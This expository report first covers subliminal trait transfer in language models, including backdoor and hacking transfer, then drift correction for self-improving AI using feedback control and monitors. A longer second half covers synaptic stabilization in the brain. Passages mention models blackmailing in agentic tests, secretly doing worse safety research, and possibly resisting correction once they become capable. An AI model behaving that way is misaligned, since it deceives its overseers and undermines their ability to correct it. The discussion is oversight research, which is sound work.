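A model with two parameters, a and b, shows how unrelated data can transmit a trait. Suppose a is the model's fondness for owls, and one of its numerical outputs is 0.1a + b. Raising a by 1 in the teacher raises this output by 0.1. A student that learns to match it by gradient descent mostly raises b and acquires only 1% of the teacher's added fondness. If the student must also match a second output, 0.1a − b, it can match both only by raising a by 1 without changing b. It then acquires all of the added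 fondness, although neither output has anything to do with owls.

The proof covers one small step from a shared starting point, so it doesn't guarantee that a long training run keeps moving in the same direction, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested multi-step training on small networks that had ten outputs for recognizing handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognize digits. The student started with the same weights and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise, yet it recognized 55% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing.

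On 78% of steps, the student's updates overlapped with the direction that improves digit recognition, but the average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction. Removing this overlap at every step cut accuracy to 10% without slowing the student's learning of the extra outputs. A KL penalty that faded during training mostly delayed the effect, and accuracy still reached 49%. Removing the overlap works better, but developers can do it only for traits they already know how to measure.

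Transfer is less reliable in language models. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the student mainly learns a single direction in its internal activations. If adding that direction to the original model didn't produce the preference, as with raccoons and frogs, the student didn't acquire it either. The effect appeared only when they trained a small set of added parameters with an optimizer that scales each parameter's updates separately. Transfer generally fails between different models because they represent concepts differently. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers also destroys the signal.

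Other results suggest that this kind of transfer is more widespread. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences transferred in eight new kinds of fine-tuning task, and presents a method that identifies and prevents the transfer without harming performance. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that a tendency to hack and a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) can also transfer, though the effect depends heavily on the setup.

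Self-training loops usually meet the main condition, because the teacher and the student are versions of the same model. The teacher still needs to differ from the student, since Δ_T is zero if they are identical. A special prompt or an earlier round of training can create that difference. Good traits could pass through the data in the same way, so choosing the teacher carefully matters more than reading its output carefully.

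### Correcting drift by feedback

A 2025 proposal applies control engineering to this problem. No launch is accurate enough to get a spacecraft to Mars on its own, so operators measure the spacecraft's position and correct its course along the way. Developers of a model that repeatedly improves itself would likewise need sensors, such as safety tests and tools for inspecting the model's internals. They would also need actuators, which are ways to change the model, such as further training or direct edits to its activations. Finally, they would need a target to tell which changes were errors. The model could then start with values that were only roughly right.

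A simple equation shows what such corrections can achieve. Let D(t) be the distance between a value and its target after round t. Correction removes a share r of this distance before the next round, and training then adds a new drift d:

D(t+1) = (1 − r) D(t) + d

If each round of training adds drift of d = 0.02 and each correction removes a fraction r = 0.25 of the total, drift settles at d/r, or 0.08. From then on, each correction reduces it to 0.06 and the next round of training brings it back to 0.08. Fresh data limit the drift of the mean in the Gaussian example in the same way. If no test measures a value, r is zero for that value and its drift keeps growing.

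| Rounds | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured drift | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Unmeasured drift | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The second row assumes that every round causes drift in the same direction. If the direction were random, unmeasured drift would grow more slowly, typically reaching about 0.14 after 50 rounds, but it would still grow without limit.

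Drift may also cause more drift, for instance if a less cautious model generates less cautious training data. Suppose drift grows by a fraction g in each round before correction. It then settles only if (1 − r)(1 + g) is below 1, so g must be below one third when r = 0.25. With g = 0.2, drift settles at 0.20 instead of 0.08.

Critics of the proposal object that measurement is the hard part. If developers could reliably measure how far a model was from good values, they could train it on that measurement directly and would hardly need control theory. If they can't, the controller will rely on faulty measurements. The critics seem right about the difficulty of measurement, but they overlook a use for imperfect tests. Even if a test would be easy to game as a reward, developers can use it to decide when to stop or return to an earlier version, provided they don't select models on it so often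 that it becomes a reward in practice.

Critics also doubt that values change smoothly enough for small corrections to work. The refund agent, which changed abruptly after one rewarded mistake, is evidence for their view. Some pessimists have a deeper objection. They believe that an early model may already have the wrong goals and accept correction only because it is too weak to gain by resisting. If so, r in the equation would fall toward zero as the model became more capable, and past success at holding drift to 0.08 would be weak evidence about the next round.

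Monitors also detect some kinds of failure better than others. Das and colleagues built one that read an agent's written reasoning and caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs, with false alarms on 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures from changed instructions or memory, but only 55% of those from changed tools, where the agent's reasoning can look harmless because the fault is inside the tool.

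### A drift threshold in use

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, put a version of this idea into practice. Qwen3-8B answered 189 programming, maths and factual questions, then revised each answer for up to 20 cycles. After each cycle, a program compared the new answer with the first one and calculated a drift index:

0.38 × meaning + 0.12 × vocabulary + 0.21 × format + 0.29 × distribution

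Each term measures one kind of change, and the "distribution" term measures shifts across recent answers. The program stopped revising if the index rose above 0.44, a threshold calibrated on 18 tasks, or if other checks failed.

| | Average drift index | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.320 | 18.3% |
| Maths | 0.330 | 16.8% |
| Factual questions | 0.354 | 3.8% |

Comparing each answer with the first one is a good design choice. If each version were compared only with the one before, a drift of 0.02 would pass every time, however large the total drift became.

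The index is a doubtful measure of values. An answer unrelated in meaning to the original, with a cosine similarity of zero, scores 0.5 on the first term, which adds only 0.19 to the index. The index also counts a corrected mistake as drift. Separate checks found 170 violations on the factual questions, more than half of them fabrications, although average drift on those questions was well below the threshold.

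Sahoo and colleagues changed the model's answers through repeated prompting and never updated its weights, so the results don't show that the threshold would control drift in training. They also didn't run a comparison without the monitor, and they report two different figures for the share of tasks that converged, 27.5% and 91.5%. The experiment is best read as a demonstration of how to build a monitor.

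### Do corrections reach untested behaviour?

The unmeasured row of the table assumes that correcting one behaviour has no effect on others, which may be too pessimistic. If a fifth of each correction carried over to an untested value, r for that value would be 0.05, and its drift would level off at 0.40 instead of growing forever.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026), a paper from Anthropic, reports encouraging evidence of such carry-over. The researchers trained older Claude models on conversations in which the model advises a user about an ethical dilemma. This cut the models' misconduct to about zero on a test where they act as agents and face a fictional dilemma themselves. About 3 million tokens of advice worked as well on that test as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling it, and led to better results on a separate audit. It also helped to train the models on stories about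 well-behaved AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Those gains survived later reinforcement learning.

Training on scenarios that resembled the test generalized less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost stopped blackmailing but still misbehaved in situations unlike its training scenarios. Explaining the reasons for good conduct may generalize better than training on particular cases, but success on a few tests doesn't show how far.

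Tests could also miss some kinds of drift that they seem to cover. For example, a model might start doing worse work on safety research than on other research, without saying so, and its average score on coding tasks might hardly change. To detect the difference, developers would need two matched sets of tasks, with only one presented as safety research.

Drift of this kind would weaken the feedback loop. If developers rely on a model to write the tests and corrections for its successor, and the model does this poorly, r will be lower in the next round.

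Shao and colleagues tried to repair one of their models after Absolute Zero training had lowered its HarmBench score from 64.0% to 59.5%. Additional safety training raised the score to 62.75%, recovering 72% of the loss. This gives a rough idea of how much a correction can achieve on a behaviour that developers do test. If every later round lost and recovered in the same proportions, the score after each correction would settle about 1.7 points below the original 64.0%. Nobody has run the repeated rounds that would test this.

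### Giving the checks time

Even a good test helps less if its results arrive after several more rounds of training. The delayed-correction model from the start of the report has a counterpart here. If each correction responds to the drift measured k rounds earlier, then

D(t+1) = D(t) − r D(t−k) + d

With r = 0.25, drift still settles when the measurement is five rounds old, but at six rounds the corrections cause growing swings. If a developer updated a model every two weeks and a full evaluation took 90 days, the results would be more than six rounds old when they arrived. The developer could remove this delay by waiting for the results before updating the model again, for instance with a rule that a new model can't help build the next one for three months.

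Waiting gives people time to write new tests and try the model on long tasks, though waiting alone does nothing for values that no test covers. Only a long trial would expose a failure like the refund agent's. More computers can run many short trials at once, but they can't shorten a trial in which each step depends on a person's response to the last. No one has published a calculation of how many days are enough, and the answer probably depends on how long the model will work unsupervised.

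If a rule applied only to much stronger models, a developer could release a series of modest upgrades without triggering a wait, and drift could build up across them. Comparing each new model with the last one that went through a full evaluation would close this gap.

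## Fast stabilizers in the brain

A developer can delay the next round of training until test results arrive, but brains may be less able to wait, because their synapses can start changing within seconds of a new experience. A central question in theories of how brains learn is therefore how quickly a correction must follow a change.

### Runaway in one synapse

Suppose a neuron has a single input that fires at a rate x. The synapse has a strength, or weight, w, and the neuron fires at a rate y = wx. The simplest Hebbian rule strengthens the synapse in proportion to both rates:

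w′ = η x y

Here η is the learning rate. If x = 1, then y = w and the rule becomes w′ = ηw, so the weight grows exponentially, doubling every 0.69/η units of time.

Oja's rule, which the computer scientist Erkki Oja published in 1982, subtracts a second term:

w′ = η (x y − w y²)

With x = 1, this becomes w′ = ηw(1 − w²). The weight grows when it is below 1 and shrinks when it is above 1, so it settles at 1. A weight that starts at 0.1 reaches 0.9 after about 3/η units of time. Under the plain Hebbian rule, it would have passed 2 by then and kept doubling.

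The rule also works for a neuron with many synapses, whose firing rate is y = Σ wⱼxⱼ. Multiplying each synapse's equation by 2wⱼ and adding them up gives

(Σ wⱼ²)′ = 2η y² (1 − Σ wⱼ²)

As long as the neuron fires, the sum of the squared weights returns to 1, so the synapses compete. If two of them have weights of 0.6 and 0.8 and only the first receives input, the first weight grows at 0.384η while the second shrinks at 0.288η.

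Oja's correction acts immediately. Zenke and Gerstner tested a delayed version, in which the subtracted term uses a running average of y. With an averaging time of 0.1/η the weight settled smoothly, but with 2/η it oscillated. Small oscillations die out, shrinking to about a fifth of their size each cycle, because a deviation near the equilibrium does not grow on its own in this one-synapse model. Delay destabilizes other learning rules more easily.

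### A threshold that moves

The Bienenstock-Cooper-Munro (BCM) rule, also from 1982, is the model of the visual cortex mentioned earlier. It can weaken a synapse as well as strengthen it. A simple version is

w′ = η x y (y − θ), with θ = ȳ²/κ

where ȳ is the running average of the neuron's firing rate and κ is its target rate. Firing above the threshold θ strengthens active synapses, and firing below it weakens them.

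Suppose the target is 3 Hz, or three spikes per second. If the neuron fires steadily at 6 Hz, the threshold rises to 12 Hz, so its active synapses weaken. If it fires at 1.5 Hz, the threshold falls to 0.75 Hz and the synapses strengthen. Squaring the average rate is necessary because if the threshold simply equalled the average, a neuron firing steadily at any rate would be at its threshold, and nothing would bring it back to 3 Hz.

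As in the delayed-correction model, this sliding threshold works only if it moves quickly enough.

### Minutes in models, days in experiments

The learning rate η sets the unit of time in the equations, so researchers have to use a value that matches real synapses to find out whether "quickly enough" means seconds or days.

In 2013, Zenke and colleagues simulated a network of 25,000 neurons that fired at about 3 Hz and got more than 90% of their input from each other. Its learning rule fitted experiments on the visual cortex and included a sliding threshold. The researchers varied the time over which the threshold averaged each neuron's activity. With a learning rate raised 6.25-fold to save computation, the network stayed stable for 24 simulated hours if the averaging time was between 3 and 25 seconds. Activity grew out of control when the averaging time was longer, and the network tended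 to fall silent when it was shorter. At the lower, more realistic learning rate, the upper limit was about 167 seconds, close to the 171 seconds their theory predicted.

The homeostatic plasticity measured in experiments is much slower. In a classic experiment, cultured neurons took about 24 hours to return to their usual firing rate after a chemical disturbance. Zenke and Gerstner conclude that brains must also have "rapid compensatory processes" that counter Hebbian growth within seconds to minutes.

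They caution that any published figure for the critical timescale could be wrong by a factor of 5 or 10, though probably not by a factor of 100. A tenfold error would raise the limit from about three minutes to half an hour, which is still too short for most known forms of homeostatic plasticity. A hundredfold error would raise it to nearly five hours, and the fastest known forms might then be fast enough.

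In the theory, the limit falls with the fourth power of the firing rate, so neurons firing at 5 Hz need correction almost eight times faster than neurons firing at 3 Hz. The simulated rate of 3 Hz was comparatively high, which is one reason for the uncertainty.

Other estimates still show a large gap between the speeds of Hebbian and homeostatic plasticity. *Models of Metaplasticity* (Yger and Gilson, 2015) notes that synapses in brain slices keep changing after the triggering stimulation ends. It puts the time constant of Hebbian plasticity at about ten minutes and that of homeostatic plasticity at about a day. It also describes experiments in which weak stimulation reduced the strengthening that a later, stronger stimulation produced, an effect that lasted more than an hour. Some regulation therefore depends on recent activity, but these experiments don't show that it can stop runaway growth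 within minutes.

Modellers still add the fast stabilizers their networks need. *Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation* (2025) simulates learning in the visual cortex, and its network stays stable because the model normalizes the weights and adjusts the neurons' firing thresholds.

### Why networks need faster correction

In a recurrent network, where neurons excite each other, a small change in the weights can have a large effect. A stronger synapse makes its target neuron fire more, which increases the input to other neurons and eventually to the first one. In the 2013 simulation, a simple formula described the average firing rate when every excitatory weight was multiplied by f:

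rate = 0.163 / (1 − 0.9476 f) Hz

| Increase in all excitatory weights | 0% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average firing rate (Hz) | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 6.8 | 11 | 32 |

The formula is only approximate at high rates. It has no finite solution once the weights have grown by about 5.5%, so limiting each synapse to, say, 50% above its starting strength would not prevent runaway activity.

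This amplification also explains the three-minute limit. At 3 Hz, a very small percentage change in the weights changes the firing rate by 17.4 times that percentage. The learning rule alone has a time constant of 2,975 seconds, or about 50 minutes. Dividing that by 17.4 gives 171 seconds, which is how long a small deviation takes to grow 2.7-fold if nothing opposes it. For a single neuron driven only by outside input, the amplification would be 1 and the limit about 50 minutes.

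Real cortex may need even faster correction. Each simulated neuron had roughly 1,000 inputs from within the network, and Zenke and colleagues note that real cortical neurons presumably have more. If every synapse learns at the same rate, more synapses produce a larger combined change. Lowering each synapse's learning rate as the number of synapses increases could avoid this.

Slow forgetting doesn't solve the problem. Letting weights drift back to their starting values with a time constant of an hour raised the theoretical limit only from 171 to 179 seconds.

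### Where fast correction could come from

Oja's subtractive term weakens synapses even when they receive no input. Neuroscientists call changes at unstimulated synapses heterosynaptic plasticity and have seen it in many experiments. Some forms begin quickly after a burst of firing, which makes them promising candidates for a rapid compensatory process.

The effect could be important even if it is hard to detect. If 100 of a neuron's synapses each grow by 50%, 10,000 others of the same initial strength need to shrink by only 0.5% each to keep the total strength constant. Experimenters often measure one control synapse or none, so they could easily miss a change that small.

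The trigger for the correction is less clear. *Homeostatic role of heterosynaptic plasticity* (2015) lists several possible triggers, including calcium entering the neuron and competition between synapses for limited energy or materials. *Resource-dependent heterosynaptic spike-timing-dependent plasticity in recurrent networks with and without synaptic degeneration* (2025) models competition for resources. The model draws on experiments in which stimulating some spines, the small protrusions that carry synapses, also changed unstimulated spines nearby.

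Inhibitory neurons, which reduce the firing of other neurons, could also provide rapid feedback. *The temporal paradox of Hebbian learning and homeostatic plasticity* (Zenke, Gerstner and Ganguli, 2017) describes an experiment that imitated the increased background input a neuron receives when its network becomes more active. The imitated input quickly reduced the strengthening of synapses but not their weakening. This effect stabilized a model of one neuron, but nobody knows whether it would stabilize a large network. In a separate, simplified network model, network-wide inhibition was enough to stabilize one learning rule.

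The evidence for inhibitory plasticity, in which inhibitory synapses change, is more mixed. In some models, it quickly returns each neuron to a target firing rate, but in experiments it appears to regulate firing rates relatively slowly. Changing inhibitory synapses can also reverse the direction of later changes at excitatory ones, so the two kinds of plasticity may interact in ways that simple models leave out.

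Presynaptic inhibition is faster, taking hundreds of milliseconds, and it is reversible. When inhibitory neurons are very active, some of the chemical they release spills over to nearby excitatory synapses and weakens the signals those synapses transmit. Naumann and Sprekeler (2020), in *Presynaptic inhibition rapidly stabilises recurrent excitation in the face of plasticity*, modelled this effect in a recurrent network with a sliding threshold.

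A simplified equation shows why it helps. Let r be the network's firing rate, I its outside input and w the strength of its internal connections. If the share of signal that gets through falls with activity, then

r = I + w (1 − b r) r

where b is the strength of the presynaptic inhibition. Take I = 0.5 Hz. Without presynaptic inhibition (b = 0), the rate is 5 Hz at w = 0.9 and has no limit as w approaches 1. With b = 0.05, the rate is 2.4 Hz at w = 0.9 and 3.2 Hz at w = 1. However strong the connections become, it never exceeds 20 Hz.

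In the full model, presynaptic inhibition raised the longest workable averaging time more than tenfold, from about 5 seconds to roughly the time constant of plasticity, which the researchers had shortened to about a minute. They estimate that the corresponding limit in a real brain would be almost an hour, which would make the faster measured forms of homeostatic regulation nearly fast enough. With averaging times beyond the limit, the model's average activity stayed low, but individual neurons drifted far from their target rates. Experimenters have found presynaptic inhibition in several brain areas and species, but its role in recurrent circuits is still unclear.

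### Slowing plasticity instead

Plasticity in a living brain may be slower than the models assume, in which case the correction doesn't have to be fast. Most of the models rely on measurements from brain slices, which may lack signals that normally switch plasticity off. Dopamine, for example, affects whether synapses change and whether the changes last. Nitric oxide is another possible signal. Neurons release it in response to activity, and it spreads quickly through the surrounding tissue and decays within tens of seconds.

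The critical timescale is inversely proportional to the learning rate. If brief signals allowed plasticity only 1% of the time, the average learning rate would fall a hundredfold and that timescale would rise from three minutes to nearly five hours. A single long learning episode could still run away. Zenke, Gerstner and Ganguli also doubt that slow plasticity can be the whole explanation in areas such as the hippocampus, which has to store new events quickly.

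In *Dendrites help mitigate the plasticity-stability dilemma*, Wilmes and Clopath (2023) measured this trade-off in a simulated network of 1,000 excitatory and 250 inhibitory neurons. Reducing the learning rate, making neurons less excitable and increasing inhibition each allowed slower homeostatic regulation, but also reduced how much the synapses learned.

The trade-off was milder when Wilmes and Clopath modelled dendrites, the branches that receive most of a neuron's excitatory input. Distant parts of the dendrites are partly isolated from the cell body, so changes to synapses there affect the neuron's firing less. Doubling the learning rate only in the dendrites reduced stability less than doubling it only near the cell body, and produced larger changes in the dendritic synapses. Connecting the dendrites more strongly to the cell body reduced the benefit.

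Restricting when synapses can change isn't always enough to keep learning stable. In *Unsupervised Learning of Persistent and Sequential Activity*, Pereira and Brunel (2020) used a rule that changed a connection only when activity at one or both ends exceeded a threshold, but their network still needed an additional stabilizer. The case for slower plasticity is plausible, especially where learning takes days, but slower plasticity probably reduces the need for rapid correction without removing it.

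### How a fast set point erases memories

A fast regulator can also remove the information that neurons carry. Neurons carry information by changing their firing rates, and the regulator quickly returns those rates to one set point. If it cancels a change in firing with a time constant of two seconds, 78% of the neuron's response remains after half a second, but only 8% remains after five seconds. A slow regulator leaves the response almost unchanged at both times.

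Zenke and Gerstner demonstrated the more lasting damage in a simulation of one neuron with 440 inputs. All the inputs first fired at 2 Hz. A group of 40 then rose to 10 Hz, 20 Hz and 10 Hz again for 50 seconds each, returning to 2 Hz in between, while the other 400 stayed at 2 Hz. When the group fired at 20 Hz, the neuron received 1,600 spikes per second, up from 880. The learning rule had a sliding threshold with a target of 3 Hz, and no weight could grow beyond about six times its starting value.

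With an averaging time of one hour, the threshold hardly reacted to the extra activity, and all the weights ran to their limits. An averaging time of ten seconds kept the neuron's firing under control, but the 40 active synapses ended up weaker than the 400 others, which is the opposite of what a Hebbian rule is supposed to produce.

This happens because strong input pushes the neuron's firing above its target, and the threshold soon rises above the firing rate. Every active synapse then weakens in proportion to its input, so those receiving 20 Hz input weaken most. The same mechanism can erase a memory. If a neuron has learned to respond strongly to a face, showing that face for long enough weakens the synapses that make it respond.

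Disuse can be a problem too. In some models with a fast set point, each group of neurons may need to turn on and off regularly to keep its average activity on target. A memory would then be safe only if the brain recalled it at the right frequency.

### Two limits and a permitted range

Zenke and Gerstner propose two rapid processes, one that opposes strengthening when activity is too high and another that opposes weakening when activity is too low. Between these limits, neither process restricts Hebbian plasticity.

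A one-synapse example shows how this can store a memory. Keep the input at 1, so that the firing rate equals the weight, and set the threshold between strengthening and weakening at 1. Then add a heterosynaptic term that grows steeply with activity and a small constant strengthening:

w′ = w(w − 1) − 0.05 w⁵ + 0.09

The weight stops changing at about 0.10, 0.94 and 2.26. The middle value is unstable. A weight that starts just below it falls to 0.10, and one that starts just above it rises to 2.26. The outer values are stable, so the synapse can remain weak or strong indefinitely without a regulator pulling it toward a value in between.

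Zenke and Gerstner gave two neurons the same 440 inputs as before but used a learning rule of this kind. The first neuron came to respond to the 40 active inputs at more than 30 Hz. Its synapses from those inputs strengthened quickly and then levelled off, while the others weakened. The second neuron, which started with weaker synapses from the active inputs, kept firing at a low rate. Its weights changed little, so it could still learn something else. Neither neuron unlearned its response during long periods of stimulation or silence.

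The neuron can still give graded responses despite the two stable states. In a continuation of the simulation, its firing rate increased with the strength of the input, and its responses were much the same when the researchers repeated the series of inputs. The rule also worked in a large recurrent network, which learned four input patterns and could recall them while its synapses remained plastic.

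Fast correction can also protect memories by reducing activity without changing the stored weights. In the network that Pereira and Brunel studied, each neuron group's incoming weights were multiplied by a factor H, which followed the rule

τ H′ = (1 − r/r₀) H − H²

where r is the group's firing rate and r₀ is a constant. At a steady rate below r₀, H settles at 1 − r/r₀. A group firing at 80% of r₀ therefore uses only 20% of its stored weights, but when it falls silent, H returns to 1 and the weights regain their full effect. In the simulations, this let the network learn either sustained activity or sequences, whereas keeping the total incoming weight constant did not. Presynaptic inhibition is similar in that it temporarily reduces transmission and leaves the learned connection in place.

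The experimental evidence for two separate limits is incomplete. The constant strengthening in the example corresponds to a weak process that Zenke and Gerstner propose but experiments have not clearly established. In their full model, incoming signals trigger this process even if the receiving neuron hardly fires. In an experiment, it would appear as a slow upward drift in the baseline, which researchers could mistake for an unstable recording. To test for it directly, researchers could stimulate only the incoming side of a synapse and check whether the synapse gradually strengthens.

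Even with two limits, a neuron whose threshold for strengthening is too high may never learn to respond to anything, and many neurons may learn the same feature while others go unused. Solving these problems requires information about activity over long periods or across many neurons. Slower regulation has time to collect this information once rapid processes have made runaway activity unlikely.

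## Slow regulation in the brain and its failures

Regulation over hours and days brings neurons back toward their usual firing rates after a lasting disturbance, but it can't stop Hebbian runaway by itself. In synaptic scaling, the best-known form of this regulation, a neuron strengthens or weakens all its excitatory synapses together.

### A common factor

Researchers discovered synaptic scaling in 1998 by altering the activity of cultured cortical neurons. They estimated synaptic strength from miniature currents, the small signals that arise when a synapse spontaneously releases transmitter. These currents grew when the researchers silenced the cultures. Blocking inhibition raised firing rates at first, but over 48 hours the currents shrank and firing returned close to normal. Each synapse seemed to change in proportion to its initial strength.

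When a neuron multiplies the strengths of all its synapses by the same factor, it preserves the relative strengths that Hebbian learning created. Suppose three synapses have strengths of 10, 5 and 2, and the neuron multiplies them all by 0.78. They become 7.8, 3.9 and 1.56, so the first is still twice as strong as the second and five times as strong as the third. Subtracting 1.25 from each would remove about the same total strength, but it would distort these ratios, making the first more than 11 times as strong as the third.

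*Cell-Type-Specific Synaptic Scaling Mechanisms Differentially Contribute to Associative Learning* uses a standard equation for scaling:

τ w′ = (1 − r/θ) w

Here r is the neuron's firing rate, θ is its set point and τ sets the speed. If τ is one day and the neuron fires 20% above its set point, every weight shrinks at a rate of 20% per day. Because the percentage is the same for all the neuron's weights, the ratio between any two stays constant.

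Later experiments cast doubt on both parts of this picture. In *Upward synaptic scaling is dependent on neurotransmission rather than spiking*, one drug stopped all firing, while another blocked the main receptors for excitatory signals and reduced firing only moderately. If neurons were responding to their own firing rates, the first drug should have had the larger effect. But miniature currents grew by similar amounts, to 147% of normal with the first drug and 143% with the second.

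*GABAergic synaptic scaling is triggered by changes in spiking activity* (Gonzalez-Islas, Sabra and colleagues, 2024) describes a further test in which researchers used light to restore firing while the receptors remained blocked. The excitatory synapses still scaled up by the same amount. The scaling factor also varied, from about 1.2 for weak synapses to 1.5 for strong ones. Synapses with strengths of 2 and 10 would become 2.4 and 15, raising their ratio from 5 to 6.25. *Homeostatic Plasticity Studied Using In Vivo Hippocampal Activity-Blockade* found no common factor in the living hippocampus either.

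Inhibitory synapses fit the original theory better. When Gonzalez-Islas and colleagues blocked the excitatory receptors, nearly all inhibitory currents shrank to about half their size, and restoring firing with light prevented the shrinkage. The researchers suggest that inhibitory scaling is a better candidate for regulating firing rates, though their evidence comes from cultured neurons.

Miniature currents may also be an incomplete measure. *Distinct transmission sites within a synapse for strengthening and homeostasis* (Yang, Wong and colleagues, 2025) reports two kinds of transmission site within single synapses in the mouse visual cortex, one mostly involved in learning and the other in homeostasis. As the mice developed, the signals that synapses sent in response to firing grew stronger while miniature transmission stayed constant, so recordings of miniature currents alone would not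 have shown the change.

### Recovery after an eye closes

Closing one of a rat's eyes reduces firing in the part of the visual cortex that depends on that eye. In recordings published in 2013, firing fell for two days, then returned to normal over the next two or three, although the eye stayed closed. In a 2016 experiment that tracked individual neurons, each returned to its own earlier rate. This is stronger evidence that each neuron has its own set point, because average firing could also recover if the neurons exchanged rates.

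Torrado Pacheco, Bottorff and Turrigiano (2019), in *Sleep promotes downward firing rate homeostasis*, tested recovery in the other direction by reopening the eye on the fifth day. A day later, firing rates were on average 114% higher than before reopening. Two days after that, they were only 2% higher, and a statistical test again suggested that neurons had returned to their individual set points.

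A drug that blocks NMDA receptors, which many forms of Hebbian plasticity require, prevented the rise in firing when rats received it as the eye reopened. When they received it a day later, firing still returned to normal. This suggests that Hebbian plasticity caused the rise and a different process reversed it.

The synapses changed much less than the firing. In brain slices, miniature currents were 7% larger than in the undisturbed half of the brain at the peak, then fell by 9%. Firing in the living animals fell by half. Connections between neurons could have amplified small changes in synaptic strength, as in the simulated network described earlier. Changes in inhibition may also have contributed to the difference.

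Wu, Hengen and colleagues found in *Homeostatic mechanisms regulate distinct aspects of cortical circuit dynamics* that correlations between pairs of neurons recovered during long visual deprivation, as did the network's average activity. In their model, the correlations depended on synaptic scaling, while the firing rates depended on changes in how easily each neuron fires.

In *Subnetwork-Specific Homeostatic Plasticity in Mouse Visual Cortex In Vivo*, Barnes, Sammons and colleagues (2015) removed an eye from adult mice and found that only some excitatory neurons regained their activity, while inhibitory neurons did not recover. The excitatory neurons that recovered had tended to be active together before the eye was removed, so recovery may depend on a neuron's connections as well as its own set point.

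### Differences between layers

The six layers of the cortex recover at different speeds. Glazewski, Greenhill and Fox (2017), in *Time-course and mechanisms of homeostatic plasticity in layers 2/3 and 5*, trimmed the whiskers on one side of the face in ordinary mice and in a strain that lacks synaptic scaling, then measured responses in the area of cortex that processes touch. The table shows responses in layer 2/3 as a percentage of normal.

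| Days after trimming | 1 | 3 | 7 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mice | 48 | 80 | 127 | 135 |
| Mice without scaling | 62 | 74 | 61 | 57 |

Responses recovered only in the ordinary mice. This is good evidence that scaling contributes, although the strains may differ in other ways. Responses in the ordinary mice also overshot, apparently because layer 4 was sending stronger signals to layer 2/3.

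The two main types of excitatory neuron in layer 5 recovered at different rates after researchers trimmed a single row of whiskers. Neurons that fire in bursts recovered within three days, and their synapses then grew to 131% of normal strength by day ten. Neurons that fire regularly took about ten days to recover their responses to whisker movements. Their spontaneous firing had not recovered by then, so a neuron can restore one aspect of its activity without restoring another.

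As responses fell, the regular neurons' synapses also weakened by a common factor, first 0.74 and then 0.83. Because this proportional change appeared in the initial loss but not in the recovery, proportional change is not a reliable sign of homeostasis.

Scaling also depends on age, though two papers disagree about layer 2/3. *Homeostatic plasticity in neural development* reports that visual deprivation causes scaling in layers 4 and 6 of the visual cortex only between days 16 and 21 after birth, while scaling in layer 2/3 starts later and continues into adulthood. *Hebbian and Homeostatic Plasticity Mechanisms in Regular Spiking and Intrinsic Bursting Cells* says that scaling is limited to early life in layer 2/3 but continues in adults in layer 5. An experiment that suppressed activity in adult animals found scaling in layer 2/3, which supports the first paper's account of that layer.

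### The sleep hypothesis

Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli proposed that synapses become stronger overall during waking, and that one function of sleep, especially non-REM sleep, is to weaken them again. They called this the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis.

The evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. Torrado Pacheco and colleagues note that neurons in the frontal cortex fired faster after waking, as the hypothesis predicts, but neurons in the visual cortex did not. *Homeostatic Changes in GABA and Glutamate Receptors on Excitatory Cortical Neurons* cites recordings in which synapses became stronger during slow-wave sleep. In kittens with one eye closed, the cortex needed this kind of sleep to shift its responses toward the open eye.

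Sleep can also shift the firing rates of different neurons in opposite directions. *Sleep Promotes, and Sleep Loss Inhibits, Selective Changes in Firing Rate* found that in the mouse visual cortex, the slowest-firing neurons sped up over a day with normal sleep and the fastest-firing ones slowed down. Random variation would produce some of this pattern, since neurons with extreme rates tend to be closer to average when measured again. But sleep deprivation disrupted the pattern, so sleep probably contributes to it.

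The eye-reopening experiment partly supports the hypothesis. While firing was returning to normal, it fell during periods that were mostly sleep but not during periods that were mostly waking. Both REM and non-REM sleep had this effect. However, neurons in the undisturbed half of the brain didn't slow down during sleep. Sleep therefore seems to let neurons correct excessive firing without slowing those already at their set points. This is consistent with a critique of the hypothesis, *Erasing Synapses in Sleep*, which emphasizes that scaling weakens synapses in response to increased activity.

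Upward recovery may need the opposite conditions. In the 2013 recordings, recovery from eye closure didn't depend on sleep or waking, but in the 2016 experiment it occurred during active waking and sleep suppressed it. Separating the two directions of correction might keep them from interfering with each other. Hebbian changes don't seem to follow the same schedule, because the initial fall in firing after eye closure continued through both sleep and waking.

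### What a set point leaves free

A set point for average firing constrains only one property of a neuron that may have thousands of synapses. Suppose a neuron receives input A half the time and input B the other half. If it fires at 3 Hz for A and 1 Hz for B, its average is 2 Hz. If its synapses change so that these two rates swap, the average is still 2 Hz, so a mechanism that regulates only average firing would not correct the reversal in the neuron's preference.

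Neurons change their preferences over days and weeks, which researchers call representational drift. *Variance and invariance of neuronal long-term representations* (Clopath, Bonhoeffer and colleagues, 2017) reviews long-term recordings. Two recordings aren't enough to detect drift, because responses that vary around a fixed preference also differ from one day to the next. With drift, the differences grow over time.

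The hippocampus contains place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular location. In one experiment with mice, about 20% of the recorded neurons were place cells. Five days later, only a quarter of these cells still had a preferred location, and after another thirty days, about 15% of the original group did. Most of the cells that kept a preferred location kept the same one.

Firing rates and behaviour can stay steady during such changes. In a brain area that controls song in zebra finches, the firing patterns of individual excitatory neurons varied greatly while the average activity and the learned song remained stable. Inhibitory neurons varied less. One experiment in the area of mouse cortex that processes touch found that the average firing rate stayed constant and each neuron's overall activity stayed similar, while neurons' preferences between two neighbouring whiskers changed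 considerably over days.

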